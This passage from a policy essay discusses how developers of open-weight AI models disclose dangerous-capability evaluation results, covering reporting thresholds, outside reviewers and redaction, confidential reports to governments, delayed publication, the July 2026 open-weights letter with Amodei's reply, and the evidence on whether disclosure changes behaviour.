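In a case study, Bowen and colleagues used a set of test questions to estimate the dangerous chemistry knowledge of four closed models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Both OpenAI models are over a limit of 60%, in which case Bowen and colleagues would not want their weights published, but all four models are below a limit of 80%. A reader who knows only that a model "did not cross the threshold" can't tell which of these limits the company used, so the company should at least report the threshold along with the result.

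### Redaction and outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can read the sensitive material and give the public an overall judgment of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers evaluations that outsiders carry out at AI companies, describes several options for disclosing the findings. At one extreme, the public never learns that a review took place. Evaluators could also announce the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates, but no findings. This provides a little assurance, but readers could easily mistake the existence of a review for a good result. A standard rating would give readers more information, and would let them compare developers if the reviews were similar enough.

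The most informative option is a report over which the evaluators keep editorial control. The developer gets a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. Amodei has proposed similar limits, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive material is the weak point, because a company could argue that almost any bad result would drive away customers. The evaluators should therefore decide which requests to accept.

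These terms would improve on METR's nondisclosure agreement for the gpt-oss review. Greenblatt similarly wants experts without a conflict of interest to examine companies' evaluations and be free to comment publicly.

### Confidential reports to governments

If a developer sends its full results to a government institute in confidence, Bowen and colleagues want the institute to write a public summary for the developer to include in the model card. This would let officials check dangerous details without publishing them, and the public would still get an account that the developer did not write.

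The public summary is essential to this compromise, but companies don't always promise one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company planned to share information with governments about models with critical capabilities, but did not commit to publishing evaluation reports for models it deployed. A report that only officials can read does very little to help a hospital choose a model.

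Institutes may also have reasons to withhold results. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that an institute could harm its relationship with developers if it shares detailed results on its own initiative, even with other governments' institutes. An institute that depends on companies for voluntary access will presumably be careful about embarrassing them. Politics can also limit what institutes publish, as may have happened when the US institute stopped publishing its research in 2026. Chinese and American developers are also unlikely to send their most sensitive results to each other's governments.

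### Delayed publication

Security researchers often give a company time to repair a fault before they announce it. This works less well for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because many users won't install the fix. During the delay, attackers may also find the fault themselves before deployers are warned.

A short delay in publishing the report still makes sense if someone other than the developer can use the time, for example to patch software that the model has learned to attack. Otherwise, it is better to delay the weights than the report. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks of further safety work.

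### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Disclosure received little attention in the largest public argument about open weights in 2026. On 24 July, while US officials were considering how to respond to Kimi K3, a group of technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. The reported number of signatories grew from 25 on the first day (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*) to more than 70 (CBS News) and then 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined later.

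Most of the letter is about openness. The companies argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition, give customers more control and help the United States lead in AI. They also say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. None of these claims depends on whether developers publish their safety results.

The companies concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, because a broad community can examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. This bears on disclosure because it is a version of the argument that anyone can test the weights. The companies also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and ask the government to invest in shared evaluation frameworks. Developers' own test results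 would help show which harms are real, but the letter includes no request that developers publish them.

Amodei replied the following Monday in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, an attacker could quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon, while a defence could take years to put in place.

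He proposed mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks testing should settle the disputed claims about safety. But in his post he doesn't ask developers to publish the results or state what moderation they left out, so a company could meet his demand without telling users anything.

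Both sides have commercial interests. Wider use of open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia (Shepard, 2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have accused it of lobbying against Chinese competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies this.

The letter is compatible with disclosure at release, which would leave the weights just as open. Support for open weights evidently doesn't determine how much a company discloses, since the signatories include both OpenAI, which published detailed results from its hostile retraining of gpt-oss, and Mistral, which released its first model without a safety report.

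### Does disclosure change what people do?

There seems to be little direct evidence that disclosure at release reduces misuse. Chae and colleagues leave open whether better documentation, policies and licences would reduce it, and warn that cause and effect would be hard to establish. Their survey of model cards suggests that deployers don't choose models based on their safety documentation, though some may read it afterwards and add a filter.

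The evidence that disclosure influences other developers is a little better. OpenAI's account of hostile retraining may have encouraged Thinking Machines and the Apertus team to test altered copies of their own models, though they might have done so anyway. Meta said it would try the method but had not done so by May 2026. Other cases show only that outside pressure can lead to disclosure. Mistral added its note after Röttger's criticism, and DeepSeek expanded its safety account for *Nature*'s reviewers. Neither case shows that the disclosure made anyone safer.

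This uncertainty matters more when a disclosure takes more work to produce. A sentence saying that a model lacks moderation takes little effort, so it is worth writing even if only one deployer in a hundred acts on it. Months of testing and reporting on a weak model are harder to justify if nobody uses the results.

Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse rates between well and poorly documented models over the long term, and running controlled experiments on the people who build on them. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could ask 200 developers to build a public chatbot on the same model, give half of them the detailed Heron card and the other half the empty one, and count how many in each group add a filter.
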